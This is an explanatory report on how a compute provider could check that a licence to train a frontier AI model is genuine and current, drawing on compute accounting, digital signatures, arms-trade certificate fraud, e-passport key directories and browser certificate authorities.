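# Checking that a licence to train a frontier AI model is genuine and current

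## What a training licence would say and who would check it

A training licence is an official permission for a named organisation to carry out a large AI training run within stated limits. No international licence of this kind exists as of December 2026. Several proposals would create something like it, and some would require companies that rent out computing power to turn away customers without one. That rule works only if those companies can tell whether a licence is genuine and current. Border officers face the same problem with passports and customs officers with wildlife permits, and web browsers run a similar check on the sites they open.

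A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Software feeds the model text or other data, compares its output with the desired output and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, repeating this for weeks or months. The size of a run is the total number of floating-point operations in it, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, cite a 55-million-fold increase in training compute since 2010. They also observe that most AI developers cannot practically build and run their own data centers, so these developers rent computing power.

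### Why the operator is the proposed checker

The operator is the cloud provider or data-center company that supplies the compute. Egan and Heim focused on operators because of a gap in American export rules. The United States had restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use the same chips over the internet, and no rule required American cloud companies to verify who their customers were. Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme, based on the banking practice of establishing a client's identity before serving that client. Operators would apply it to anyone whose use of compute passed a set number of operations, keep records, and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile to the US government.

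They argue for putting the control there on practical grounds. The seller of an exported chip can't take it back or govern what the buyer does with it, whereas a rented chip stays in the operator's building, and the operator can cut off access at any moment. The operator also knows how much each customer uses, because it bills by the chip-hour.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a fuller scheme on the same basis. It would make operators responsible for securing AI systems against theft, keeping records of use, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules by limiting or refusing service. Under the last two duties, an operator could, for example, confirm that a deployed system has an adequate licence or restrict customers who lack a developer's licence. The paper notes that governments already use private companies in this way. Airlines must verify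 passengers' identities and refuse boarding in specified cases, and banks must keep records and act against illicit flows of money.

According to Heim and colleagues, an operator could probably use billing data and basic technical data on how its hardware is running to work out whether a job is a training run and how much compute it has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, the operator could not find out which data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Any licence condition that the operator cannot observe therefore needs another checker.

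Another weakness is that the operator and the customer may be the same firm, or two firms with a common interest, because some of the largest AI companies run their own data centers or have exclusive partnerships with data center operators. Heim and colleagues would extend the duties to internal use, so that a company could not escape them by declining to call itself a customer. That closes the legal loophole, but a company checking its own licence would still have an incentive to approve it. For in-house training, someone from outside would have to repeat the check.

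### Where licensing stands in December 2026

The American bill closest to a training licence is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out a permanent ban on systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place, and prison terms of up to 20 years. It does not mention a licence to train. Press accounts of the bill describe several kinds of permission, and they differ on whether a company would need one to train a model or only to release it.

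News reports differ on when companies would need government approval. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, mentions federal approval only before deployment. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need government authorization to develop or distribute a qualifying model, and separate approval before deploying it. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the House version, H.R. 10538, as a permitting process in which a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue credentials for work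 on "advanced" AI.

These accounts are compatible if the bill has two gates, one before development and one before release, and Roll Call's phrase "final approval" fits that reading. Two of the four describe the earlier gate outright, and its omission from a short news story is weak evidence against it. But if a company only has to file a plan, rather than obtain a permit, it has no permission to show an operator. None of the four accounts mentions a duty on operators to ask for one. Wilkins reports that AI companies would have to open their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers, to the department's secretary, which suggests that the government itself would carry out inspections.

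The bill's prospects are uncertain. In September, the Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and Tom's Guide reported that it was still in committee. After the November elections, Wilkins wrote that it was gaining support among the incoming Democratic majority but could not say whether moderates would back it. The bill lapses when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

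An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would restrict release rather than training. Legisletter's *S. 2938* says the bill applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, whose developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The text of the bill at Congress.wiki forbids deployment by anyone who has not complied, with fines of at least $1,000,000 a day. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligence, explains that the bill also calls for a recommendation to Congress within 360 days on permanent federal oversight, and that this recommendation may include licences. The federal government's existing process is milder. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose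 Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release.

Even less exists abroad. The Sanders–Casar bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department to pursue international agreements, but Roll Call reported the same week that President Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Heim and colleagues think their scheme can work only if many countries adopt it, because training would otherwise move to wherever oversight is lightest.

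The main objection to licensing concerns its scope and the power it concentrates. Whoever grants the licences decides which companies may build the most capable systems, and can favour the established ones, punish critics or extend the requirement to more companies year by year. The Sanders–Casar bill is open to this objection because, on Wilkins's account, the secretary would have total authority to define "advanced" AI and could move the threshold as the technology develops. Supporters of compute thresholds reply that few companies would be covered. Heim and colleagues have in mind only customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and they expect a limited effect on competition, though they leave a full analysis of that to others. This answers the worry about scope better than the worry about power. Congress could leave officials less room for favouritism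 by writing a fixed number into the statute, as S. 2938 does. But a fixed number becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same capability from less compute, which is why Egan and Heim wanted government to reassess the threshold periodically. It is hard to let officials update the threshold while also limiting their discretion.

### The fields of a licence and the four questions

No such licence exists, so its contents have to be worked out from the decisions an operator would need to make. It seems to need at least seven fields.

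| Field | Invented example | What the operator compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer, the authority that grants and signs the licence | A national AI authority | The list of authorities the operator accepts |
| Holder, the organisation to which the issuer granted it | Legal name, company-register number and public key | The customer asking for the chips |
| Serial number | 2027-0041 | The issuer's list of withdrawn licences |
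| Compute cap, the largest amount of computation allowed | 10^26 FLOP | The size of the planned run and the compute already used |
| Sites | Two named data centers | The location of the chips |
| Start and end dates | 1 March to 31 August 2027 | Today's date and the planned end of the run |
| Conditions | A safety test before the run passes half the cap | Evidence that the holder has met them |

An operator with such a document on the screen has four things to establish:

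1. Is the licence genuine? Did the issuer really grant it, in exactly these words and numbers?
2. Is it current? Has it begun, has it not yet ended, and has the issuer not withdrawn it in the meantime?
3. Does it cover this run, at this size, in this place and on these conditions?
4. Is this customer the holder?

A licence that fails any one of these four tests does not authorise the training run. For example, a company that merely has a copy of another company's licence has no permission to train, even if that licence is genuine, is current and has a large enough cap. The failures also need different remedies. Better forgery protection won't catch a licence that the issuer has since withdrawn, and even an up-to-date list of withdrawals won't show whether the cap is too small.

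### Counting compute against the cap

To establish whether a licence covers a run, the operator needs some arithmetic. The compute in a run is

FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds.

Speed here means the chip's top speed in FLOP per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.

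An Nvidia H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 such chips perform about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP per day. They would reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

The operator can get such a figure without watching the customer's program. Egan and Heim point out that the chip-hours operators already bill for can be converted into operations. At the figures above, one chip-hour is 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, so the whole cap is about 69 million chip-hours.

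Utilisation is the least certain number in the formula. Chip-hours are on the invoice and the top speed is on the manufacturer's data sheet, but utilisation depends on how well the customer has written its software. A run would reach the same cap in about 39 days at 30% utilisation and about 23 days at 50%. An operator that knew only the chip-hours could still be sure that the run had not broken the cap in its first eleven and a half days, because even at 100% utilisation the chips could not have performed 10^26 FLOP by then. After that, it would need a measurement of utilisation. The issuer could avoid disputes over utilisation by counting every chip as though it ran at top speed and setting the cap correspondingly higher. It would also have to specify which kind of arithmetic counts, since the same chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

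All this assumes that the operator sees the whole run. A holder that trains with several operators could stay under the cap at each one but exceed it in total.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A licence issued as a scanned letter is easy to alter. The standard protection for a digital document is a digital signature, a code that shows who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since.

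A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. If the cap in a licence is changed from 10^26 to 10^27, the new hash looks nothing like the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can be used to identify the exact text of a licence.

The other is the key pair, two linked numbers of which the owner keeps one secret and publishes the other. RSA, a scheme from 1977, shows how the link works. The issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, to itself. To sign a file with hash h it computes s = h^d mod n, where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The checker computes s^e mod n and sees whether the result is h. With toy numbers, let n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and suppose that the hash of the licence is 4. The signature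 is 4^7 mod 33, which is 16. The checker works out 16^3 mod 33 and gets 4 back, so the signature holds. If someone has altered the licence and its hash is now 5, the checker still gets 4 from the signature, and the mismatch gives the alteration away. Anyone can find the secret d here by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys use an n of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to split with ordinary computers in any reasonable time. (Real schemes also pad the hash before signing it, a refinement that does not change the idea.)

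So far the checker knows only that the owner of a certain secret key signed the file. To find out who that owner is, the checker needs a certificate, which is a signed file stating that a given public key belongs to a given party. The certificate's own signature must be checked in the same way, and so on up to a root key, which the checker has obtained by a separate, trusted route and accepts without further proof. The sequence from root key to certificate to signed licence is called a chain of trust. For example, an operator might hold the root key of an international body, which signs certificates for national authorities, which in turn sign licences. Who should be at the top of the chain, and whether some body should certify whole jurisdictions, are political questions.

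A certificate or licence can end by expiry or revocation. It expires on its end date, which is part of the signed file, so anyone can check it. The issuer can also revoke it by withdrawing it before that date. Revocation happens after the file is signed, so the file can't record it, and a revoked licence looks the same as a valid one. The operator therefore has to get the licence's current status from the issuer. Revocation could well arise under the Sanders–Casar bill, as Tom's Guide reports that companies that broke the law could lose their authorization to operate.

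### One check from start to finish

Suppose that a customer asks an operator for 100,000 chips for 25 days and uploads a signed licence with a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

The operator's software first checks the chain of trust. It uses a preinstalled root key to check the signature on the national authority's certificate, which contains the authority's public key. It then uses that public key to check the licence's signature against a freshly computed hash of the licence. If both signatures are valid, the authority's key signed this exact text, and the licence is genuine in the sense that nobody forged or altered it.

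To confirm that the licence is current, the software compares its start and end dates with the clock, then queries the issuer's server to check whether its serial number is on the list of withdrawn licences. The signature authenticates the dates but can't show whether the licence has since been withdrawn. If the server is down, the operator must therefore either risk turning away a customer with a valid licence or risk serving one whose licence has been withdrawn.

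Coverage takes the arithmetic. Twenty-five days at 40% utilisation come to about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the cap, though the run would break it if utilisation rose above about 46%. The operator knows where its own chips are and can compare that with the listed sites. It cannot learn from the file how much of the cap the holder has already spent elsewhere. A condition such as a safety test halfway through needs evidence that does not yet exist, so part of this check must wait until the run is under way. (Some proposals would build the limit into the chip itself, which would stop when its permission ran out.)

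The operator also has to check that the customer is the licence holder. Anyone can copy a licence file, so having one doesn't show this, which is why the licence includes the holder's public key. The operator sends the customer a random number to sign. If the signature matches the key in the licence, the customer controls the holder's secret key. The number is new each time, so an earlier signature can't be reused.

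The signature on the licence therefore rules out forgery and alteration, and gives the operator figures it can trust for the other checks. This protection depends on the people at the issuing authority. A thief with the authority's secret key could sign licences that pass every test above, and so could an official whom an applicant had deceived or bribed. In the official's case, which is called misissuance, the signature is valid but the authority should never have granted the licence. The customer's key has a similar limit, since a company can lend its key to another company as easily as a password, and the borrower can then correctly sign the operator's random number.

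## Forged and misused end-use certificates in the arms trade

Arms traffickers have presented false permissions to officials for decades, so the arms trade shows which parts of a licensing system people attack. An export licence is a government's permission to send particular weapons abroad. Before granting it, the government usually asks the exporter for an end-use certificate (also called an end-user certificate), a statement by or on behalf of the buyer. Bromley and Griffiths (2010), in *End-User Certificates*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), list the certificate's minimum contents as the goods, the destination country and the end user. The buyer often also promises to use the weapons only for a stated purpose and not to pass them on without the exporting state's consent.

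A licensing officer reads the end-use certificate when deciding whether to grant the export licence, and a customs officer reads the export licence when the weapons reach the port. Like an AI operator, the customs officer has to act on a permission that somebody else granted. The end-use certificate corresponds to the papers that an AI company would send to the issuer with its application for a training licence. If the buyer of the weapons is a private company, its government may also supply an import licence, which permits the company to bring the weapons in, or an import certificate, which confirms that the company intends to.

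Traffickers concentrate on the earlier step, getting the export licence. *Who's Buying?*, a chapter in the 2008 yearbook of the research group Small Arms Survey, explains that once a trafficker has a licence, getting the weapons past customs is usually fairly easy. None of the cases below involves a forged export licence. A trafficker with a convincing end-use certificate has little need to forge a licence, because the licensing authority will issue a genuine one.

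### Four kinds of fraud

The crudest method is to invent the certificate. A Polish licensing officer once approved a sale of weapons to Yemen on a certificate from the "People's Democratic Republic of Yemen", a state that had ceased to exist two years earlier. The weapons went to Croatia. In the Otterloo case, which the Organization of American States reported on in 2003, a broker diverted Nicaraguan arms to Colombian rebels. According to Small Arms Survey, the broker had apparently obtained a blank Panamanian police purchase order and forged the signatures on it.

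In a third case, described in *Brokering and Arms Diversion* (2025), United Nations experts investigating arms deliveries to Liberia found that an Egyptian dealer had resold rifles to a company in Guinea using a Guinean end-use certificate. The Russian broker Viktor Bout then flew the rifles from Entebbe in Uganda to Liberia, whose government was under an arms embargo. The Guinean authorities and the company both called the certificate a forgery. It may well have been one, but the government would also have had reason to say so if one of its officials had sold the certificate.

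The second kind of fraud is altering a real certificate. A trafficker could raise the quantity after an official has signed, but often has an easier option because some officials sign incomplete certificates. Small Arms Survey describes one from 2003 on Rwandan Defence Ministry letterhead. An authorised official had signed it, but it had no date, contract number, supplier or description of the goods. A trafficker can add such details later to suit the deal, and can copy the form to cover several deals.

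Bromley and Griffiths reproduce two more certificates of this sort. One, allegedly from the Ministry of Security of Equatorial Guinea in 2005, does not identify the exporter, so several brokers could have used it in several countries. The other, allegedly from Chad, has no government seal, and the space for its number is blank. A third certificate, allegedly Tanzanian, was much more complete, but a broker other than the one named on it still used it in an application. The exporting state's law did not prohibit this.

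The third kind is a real form signed by a corrupt official. Small Arms Survey distinguishes two grades. In the cheaper grade, the official signs the certificate but will not vouch for it if the exporting country calls to check. One investigator reported prices of $200 for the Rwandan certificate and $2,000 for one from Chad, though these figures rest on one person's experience. In the more expensive grade, the official also promises to assure any caller that the deal is legitimate, sometimes for a percentage of its value. Traffickers used the cheaper certificates widely after the Cold War, especially in Africa, which suggests that licensing officers did not routinely call, since doing so would have made these certificates nearly worthless.

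In the fourth kind, the document is authentic but the goods go elsewhere. The best-documented example concerns weapons from Bosnia in 2005. Bromley and Griffiths describe a Swiss import certificate for 30,000 AK-47-type rifles, 59 million rounds of ammunition, 2,770 light machine guns, 300 sniper rifles and 113 heavy machine guns. Only 4,272 of the rifles, and perhaps 2,273 of the machine guns, went to Switzerland. The other arms exported on that certificate went to Iraqi government forces. The European Union's military mission in Bosnia counted 11,960 rifles and about 25 million rounds sent to Iraq on Swiss import certificates.

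Swiss rules provided a way to detect the diversion. An importer had to prove with customs receipts that the goods had arrived, and had to return an unused certificate or report a partly used one before it expired. The broker cancelled the licence in August 2005, after all the shipments to Iraq, and the notice reached the Swiss authorities after the legal deadline. They opened an investigation in late 2007. The broker maintained that someone else had used the papers without his knowledge, which would make this a case of identity misuse as well as diversion.

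Britain had a similar problem in the same year. Exporters used British import licences to obtain Bosnian permission for a transfer that included more than 100,000 AK-47-type rifles. At least 78,000 rifles arrived in Britain, but at least one shipment went to Iraqi government forces. British customs claimed to check every commercial import of firearms, but acknowledged that an officer might look only at the documents if the importer was well known.

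Arms are sometimes diverted without anyone lying. *Tackling (Arms)Diversion*, by the Belgian research institute GRIP, includes the case of arms that Bulgaria sold legally to Iraq and that Islamic State seized in 2014. In *Mitigating Risks of Diversion*, Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons found in war zones, reports that it most often documents diversion after delivery to the intended user. It attributes this partly to its investigators working where battlefield capture is common. A sample collected at licensing offices would presumably contain more bad paperwork.

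### How often states check

*Study on the Development of a Framework for Improving End-Use and End-User…* (Wood and Danssaert, 2011), written for the UN disarmament office, distinguishes two checks a licensing officer can make on a certificate, authentication and verification. Authentication establishes that the signature and seal are real and that the signatory had the authority to sign. Verification establishes that the contents are true and that the buyer is suitable. A certificate from a bribed official passes authentication but fails verification.

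Authenticating a paper document usually means sending it to an embassy in the buyer's country. A 1961 treaty provides a shortcut called an apostille, a standard attachment in which a designated authority confirms who signed a public document and in what capacity. Officials in other member countries should then accept the signature without further proof. An apostille does roughly what a certificate does for a digital signature, and neither confirms that the document's contents are true.

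Small Arms Survey concluded that a phone call to the supposed signatory would expose any invented certificate and any of the cheaper corrupt ones. It examined the ten leading exporters of small arms: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, China, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their laws looked nearly complete. Italy and China assigned certificate checks to their embassies, and Belgium required checks in principle but allowed exceptions case by case. But with rare exceptions, the ten governments published nothing on what their officials did in practice, and the researchers could not establish how often anyone phoned the signatory. Only the United Kingdom and the United States reported monitoring how buyers used the weapons after delivery, and both did so selectively.

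Later studies describe the gaps more fully but still don't establish how often certificates are forged or misused. Bromley and Griffiths found that licensing authorities often failed to scrutinise documents properly. Wood and Danssaert compared national forms and found that only two countries in their sample, Azerbaijan and Romania, routinely put an expiry date on certificates, and both set it at six months. Without an expiry date, a checker can't tell whether a certificate is still in force. Some forms also lacked an individual reference number, which the issuing authority would need to list a certificate as used or withdrawn. Conflict Armament Research's *End-User Documentation* analysed documents from actual deliveries and described export certification practices as "deeply inconsistent".

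One reason for this weakness is the lack of a common form. An officer in a transit country who has never seen a real Chadian certificate has little to compare a doubtful one with. In 2006 a proposal for a UN expert group on end-user certification failed to win consensus. Two years later the UN Secretary-General called for an international framework to authenticate and standardise certificates. Brazil, Liechtenstein, Mexico and Peru supported standardisation in the Security Council debate, while the United States warned that brokers could produce forgeries and argued for inspections before and after shipment. The American argument was partly right, since a standard form would not prevent diversion, but such a form would have made the Rwandan certificate, which lacked a date and supplier, easier to reject.

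The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe got further, with 47 of its 56 participating states having exchanged sample end-use certificates by September 2009. But the governments whose certificates caused the most trouble were largely in Africa, Asia and the Americas, outside the exchange.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect in 2014, has not resolved these problems. *A Menu of Options to Enhance the Common Understanding of End Use/r Control Systems*, written by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, to inform discussion before the treaty conferences of 2019 and 2020, still listed a common template and an exchange of authentication methods as ideas to explore. In *The Arms Trade Treaty Preventing Diversion Through End-Use and End-User Controls*, Domit, Stohl and colleagues (2025) warn that poorly implemented controls can contribute to diversion, and they see unused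 potential in the existing ones. Control Arms' *CSP12 Document Summaries* (2026) shows that treaty members still have different national rules on arms brokers, some of which apply only within a country's borders while others also cover its nationals abroad. Agreement has probably become harder to reach, since SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* describes international controls as under significant strain in 2025, with states increasingly acting alone.

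Embassies have few staff to spare for checking end-use certificates, and some exporting states have no embassy in the buyer's country. If a buyer breaks its promises, the exporting state can often do little except refuse future licences. The exporting state also has a conflict of interest, because it loses a sale if it rejects a doubtful certificate, while the harm from accepting one falls mostly on people in another country. An AI operator would face the same conflict when deciding whether to turn away a customer worth a hundred million dollars.

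### Whether anyone knows the rate of forgery

No figure exists for how often end-use certificates are forged. The closest data Small Arms Survey reports come from Blue Lantern, the programme through which US embassies investigate selected arms exports. In fiscal year 2006, officials made 613 checks, covering slightly under 1% of all licence applications and other export requests. Of the 489 cases they closed, 94 (19%) ended in an "unfavorable" finding.

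The applications that were checked were probably worse than average, because American officials screen for warning signs such as unfamiliar foreign parties and odd shipping routes. If every unchecked application was sound, the 94 unfavourable cases would be about 0.15% of the total of just over 61,000. The true rate of unfavourable cases could therefore lie almost anywhere between 0.15% and 19%, and even those limits assume that the investigators missed nothing. Forgery accounts for an unknown share of these cases, because an application can receive an unfavourable finding for other reasons.

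Counts of diverted weapons don't show how common forgery is. GRIP cites more than 11,093 cases that Conflict Armament Research has documented in 23 countries since 2011, but nobody knows how many lawful transfers to compare them with. Designers of AI licences can therefore learn methods of forgery from the arms trade, but not how often to expect it.

### What carries over to AI licences

A digital signature would stop the invented licence, provided that operators check it against a list of current issuers. If the list were out of date, software could still accept the key of an abolished authority, which would be the same kind of mistake the officer made in the Polish case. A signature would also stop alteration, including filling in blanks. It would not stop an issuer from signing a licence that was too vague, so operators' software should refuse any licence without a named holder, a serial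 number, a cap and an end date.

Copied licences need a different defence, which is to test whether the customer controls the licence holder's key. For arms exports, the Swedish authorities supply their own end-use certificate form on banknote paper and get the signed copy back through their embassy in the buyer's country, so the exporter is not the only source of the document. As a further precaution, an operator could likewise fetch the licence from the issuer and ignore any file the customer uploads.

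A digital signature could make matters worse when an official is corrupt. If the official was bribed only to sign a paper certificate, the fraud fails as soon as someone calls to check, because the official has not been paid to lie. A digitally signed licence passes every automatic check without further help from the official, so the smaller bribe in effect buys a licence as good as one from an official who was also paid to vouch for it. Guarding against this requires either controls inside the issuing authority, such as having a second official approve each licence, or outsiders who can see what it has issued. Wildlife permits have the same weakness, as corrupt offices can issue those too.

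The signature also doesn't show whether the application was truthful. An AI company would presumably have to tell the issuer who owns it, what it plans to train and which safety tests it has run. If the company lied, it would hold a genuine licence obtained with false papers, as arms traffickers did with their export licences. Judging by the arms trade, this kind of fraud is more likely than a forged licence, and only the issuer is well placed to catch it.

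With diversion, AI has an advantage. A rifle leaves the exporting country, and eight of the ten leading exporters reported no monitoring after that. Rented chips stay with the operator. What can leave is access, which the holder may hand to another company, and the finished model, which is a set of files that anyone holding them can copy. (Smuggled chips are a separate problem, because they escape the operator altogether.)

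The small number of AI training licences should make them much easier to check. American officials checked under 1% of arms applications because there were over 61,000 of them. If an AI issuer granted 50 licences a year, a programme the size of Blue Lantern could investigate each one twelve times. Phoning the issuer about every licence would cost almost nothing compared with the training run.

Having few operators also makes it less likely that a forger will find one that skips the check. Suppose each operator has a 5% chance of skipping it, independently of the others, and a company with a forged licence tries them one after another. With ten operators, the chance that at least one skips the check is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With a hundred operators, it is over 99%. These figures assume that a refusal has no consequences. If operators had to report a failed check to the issuer and to one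 another, the first refusal could end the company's attempts, and its chance of success would fall towards 5%.

But scarcity also makes each licence more valuable, so an applicant could afford a larger bribe. A bribe of one per cent of the cost of a $200 million training run would be $2 million, ten thousand times the reported price of the Rwandan certificate. An issuer with only 50 licences to grant can have several people examine each application, and with bribes of that size possible, it would be unwise to let any one of them sign alone.

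## How e-passports and web browsers decide whose signature counts

An operator can check the signature on a licence only if it already knows which authorities' keys to accept. Governments have solved this problem for passport chips, and browser makers have solved it for the certificates that identify websites. The biggest difference is that browser makers remove an issuer that does its job badly, while the passport system was set up with almost no way to do so.

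### From a state's root key to the border

An e-passport's chip stores the holder's details and photograph, and a digital signature over them. The technical rules come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states. ICAO's *Doc 9303, Machine Readable Travel Documents, Part 12* (2015, reissued 2021) sets out a short chain of trust. Each state has a single root key, preferably kept on equipment with no network connection. The state uses the root key to sign certificates for a series of working keys, and uses the working keys to sign passports. The passport office also copies the working key's certificate onto the chip, so any border post that reads the passport can read the certificate too.

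At the border, the software uses the working key's certificate to check the signature on the chip's data. It then uses the issuing state's root key to check the signature on that certificate, and makes sure the certificate is not on that state's revocation list. If all these checks pass, the data come from the issuing state and nobody has changed them. No higher authority vouches for the root key, because ICAO's rules forbid a state to place its root under one. The border agency must therefore have obtained the root key beforehand and checked, by phone or courier for example, that it was the right one.

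The signature does not show that the traveller is the passport's owner, so border systems also compare the traveller's face with the photograph on the chip. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they can rely on that photograph once they have checked the signature. The signature also does not show that the chip is the original, since a copy would have the same data and signature. ICAO's *ePassport Validation Roadmap Tool System Requirements* lists optional protections against cloning. In one, the chip answers a random challenge using a secret key that nobody can read out of it. An AI company would prove that it holds its licence in much the same way.

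ICAO recommends that a state sign passports with each working key for at most three months and then erase the secret half. The key's certificate stays valid for about ten years, until the last passport signed with that key has expired. If someone steals a working key, the state can revoke its certificate, but this disables the electronic check for every genuine passport that the key signed. The system cannot revoke the signature on a single passport. An AI authority that copied this design and granted 50 licences a year would sign about 12 with each key, and one theft would put all 12 in doubt. With so few licences, it could use a separate key for each, or a revocation list that names individual licences.

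Revoking a root key is much more disruptive. ICAO calls it "both extreme and difficult", because it invalidates every certificate under the root. The state then has to create a new root, send it to all the other states and have each one confirm through a separate channel that it is authentic. Travellers could still cross borders in the meantime, because a failed electronic check does not by itself make a passport invalid and the officer can examine the paper booklet. A digital training licence has no paper version to examine, so its designers would need to specify another fallback, such as a call to a known official at the issuing authority.

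### A directory without a gatekeeper

If every pair of ICAO's 193 members exchanged root keys directly, that would take 18,528 exchanges. ICAO still treats direct exchange as the main route for root certificates, but since 2007 it has also run a central database, the Public Key Directory. States upload their revocation lists and the certificates for their working keys, and anyone can download them. The directory also distributes master lists, which are signed collections of root certificates that the publishing state or organisation has decided to trust.

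ICAO has published its own master list since 2020. The list held 251 certificates in March of that year, according to Biometric Update's *ICAO publishes Master List of digital certificates for biometric passport authentication*, and 597 in the version that ICAO issued on 24 September 2026. It includes several certificates per participant because a state replaces its root every three to five years, but the old one must stay valid for up to 15 years to cover passports already in circulation.

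ICAO checks that each root certificate comes from the state named on it. A state delivers its certificate through diplomatic channels, or emails it and confirms it separately, for instance with a printed hash in the diplomatic mail. But ICAO's *Master List Policy and Procedure* (2020) says that ICAO does not assert that the certificates are trusted, and it leaves each receiving state to set its own policy. A state may install the whole list, leave out a country whose passport office it considers corrupt, or ignore the list and collect every root itself. ICAO also does not use the directory to enforce its technical standards. Since 2021 it has no longer put certificates that deviate from the specifications in a separate branch, reasoning that the directory is not a regulator.

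The directory had 110 participants in June 2026, according to ICAO (2026). Somewhat fewer are states, because ICAO's list of members also includes the European Union, the United Nations, Hong Kong and Macao. Participation is voluntary, and participants pay a fee. The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and Iran all belong, and the United States and China have seats on the board.

The founding rules contain no procedure for expelling a member. The 2008 memorandum between the participants, which appears in English in Latvia's Cabinet of Ministers' *Par Saprašanās memorandu par līdzdalību elektronisko mašīnlasāmo ceļošanas dokumentu ICAO Publiskās atslēgas* (2010), allows a participant to leave with at least a year's notice. It allows service to be cut off only when a participant is three months late with its fees, and service resumes once the participant has paid. Disputes go to ICAO's Council,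 which can only recommend a solution. ICAO's *PKD Fee Schedule 2026* (2026) refers to a newer version of the memorandum, dated January 2016, so the terms may have changed. Russia and Iran were still on the membership list in September 2025, long after many other members had imposed sanctions on them, which suggests that the practice of not expelling members has continued.

There is little evidence on how many borders perform the check. In November 2010, SecureIDNews' *E-passport inspections lagging worldwide* reported that only 20 of 80 eligible countries had joined the directory. Keesing Platform's undated *e-Passport authentication* reports that 25% of the states issuing e-passports, then over 100, read the chip at their borders. Both figures count countries, and a country could count as reading chips if just one airport had electronic gates. A border post that reads the chip may also skip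 the signature check. The 25% is therefore a poor guide to the share of border posts that perform the check, and it is probably out of date. The directory's membership has grown more than fivefold since 2010, yet in September 2026 ICAO was still urging existing participants to "redouble their efforts" to use it fully. Access to the keys does not ensure that anyone checks signatures with them, so a licensing law would have to require operators to do so.

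The passport directory can include rival states because membership commits them to very little. A country that accepts Iran's signature on a passport can still demand a visa or refuse the traveller entry. A training licence is both a signed document and the permission, so a country that told its operators to honour another country's licences would be relying on that country's safety review as well as its signature. Governments could easily build a directory of AI authorities' keys on ICAO's model, but they would find it far harder to agree on which of those authorities' decisions to accept.

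### How browser makers choose

Browser makers do judge the issuers, which are called certificate authorities. These are mostly private companies that check that an applicant controls a web address and then sign a certificate for it. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, each keep a list of the certificate authorities their software accepts. To get onto a list, an authority must pass outside audits and follow the browser maker's written rules. It must then repeat the audits every year and publicly report its own mistakes to stay on the list. If it falls short, the browser maker can remove it with a software update, and the system has no higher body to which the authority can appeal.

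An authority on a browser's list can normally sign for any website in the world, so the whole web system is about as strong as its weakest authority. Passport keys have a narrower reach. ICAO's rules link each root to its country's three-letter code, so a border system will not accept a Japanese passport signed with a Latvian key.

DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, showed how weak the browsers' system could be. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into its systems and produced at least 531 false certificates, including one that covered Google's sites. Fox-IT, the Dutch security firm that investigated, found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate, which would have let an eavesdropper read people's email. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but did not tell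 the public. The Google certificate came to light only at the end of August, seven weeks after the intruder made it, when a user in Iran asked about a warning in Chrome.

Browser makers began removing DigiNotar within days, and the company was bankrupt before the end of September. The Dutch government had used DigiNotar for many of its own online services. Some browser makers initially exempted the government's certificates, but dropped the exemption when nobody could rule out that the intruder had also reached the systems that issued them. At the government's request, Microsoft delayed its update removing DigiNotar by a week in the Netherlands, to give the government time to find replacements.

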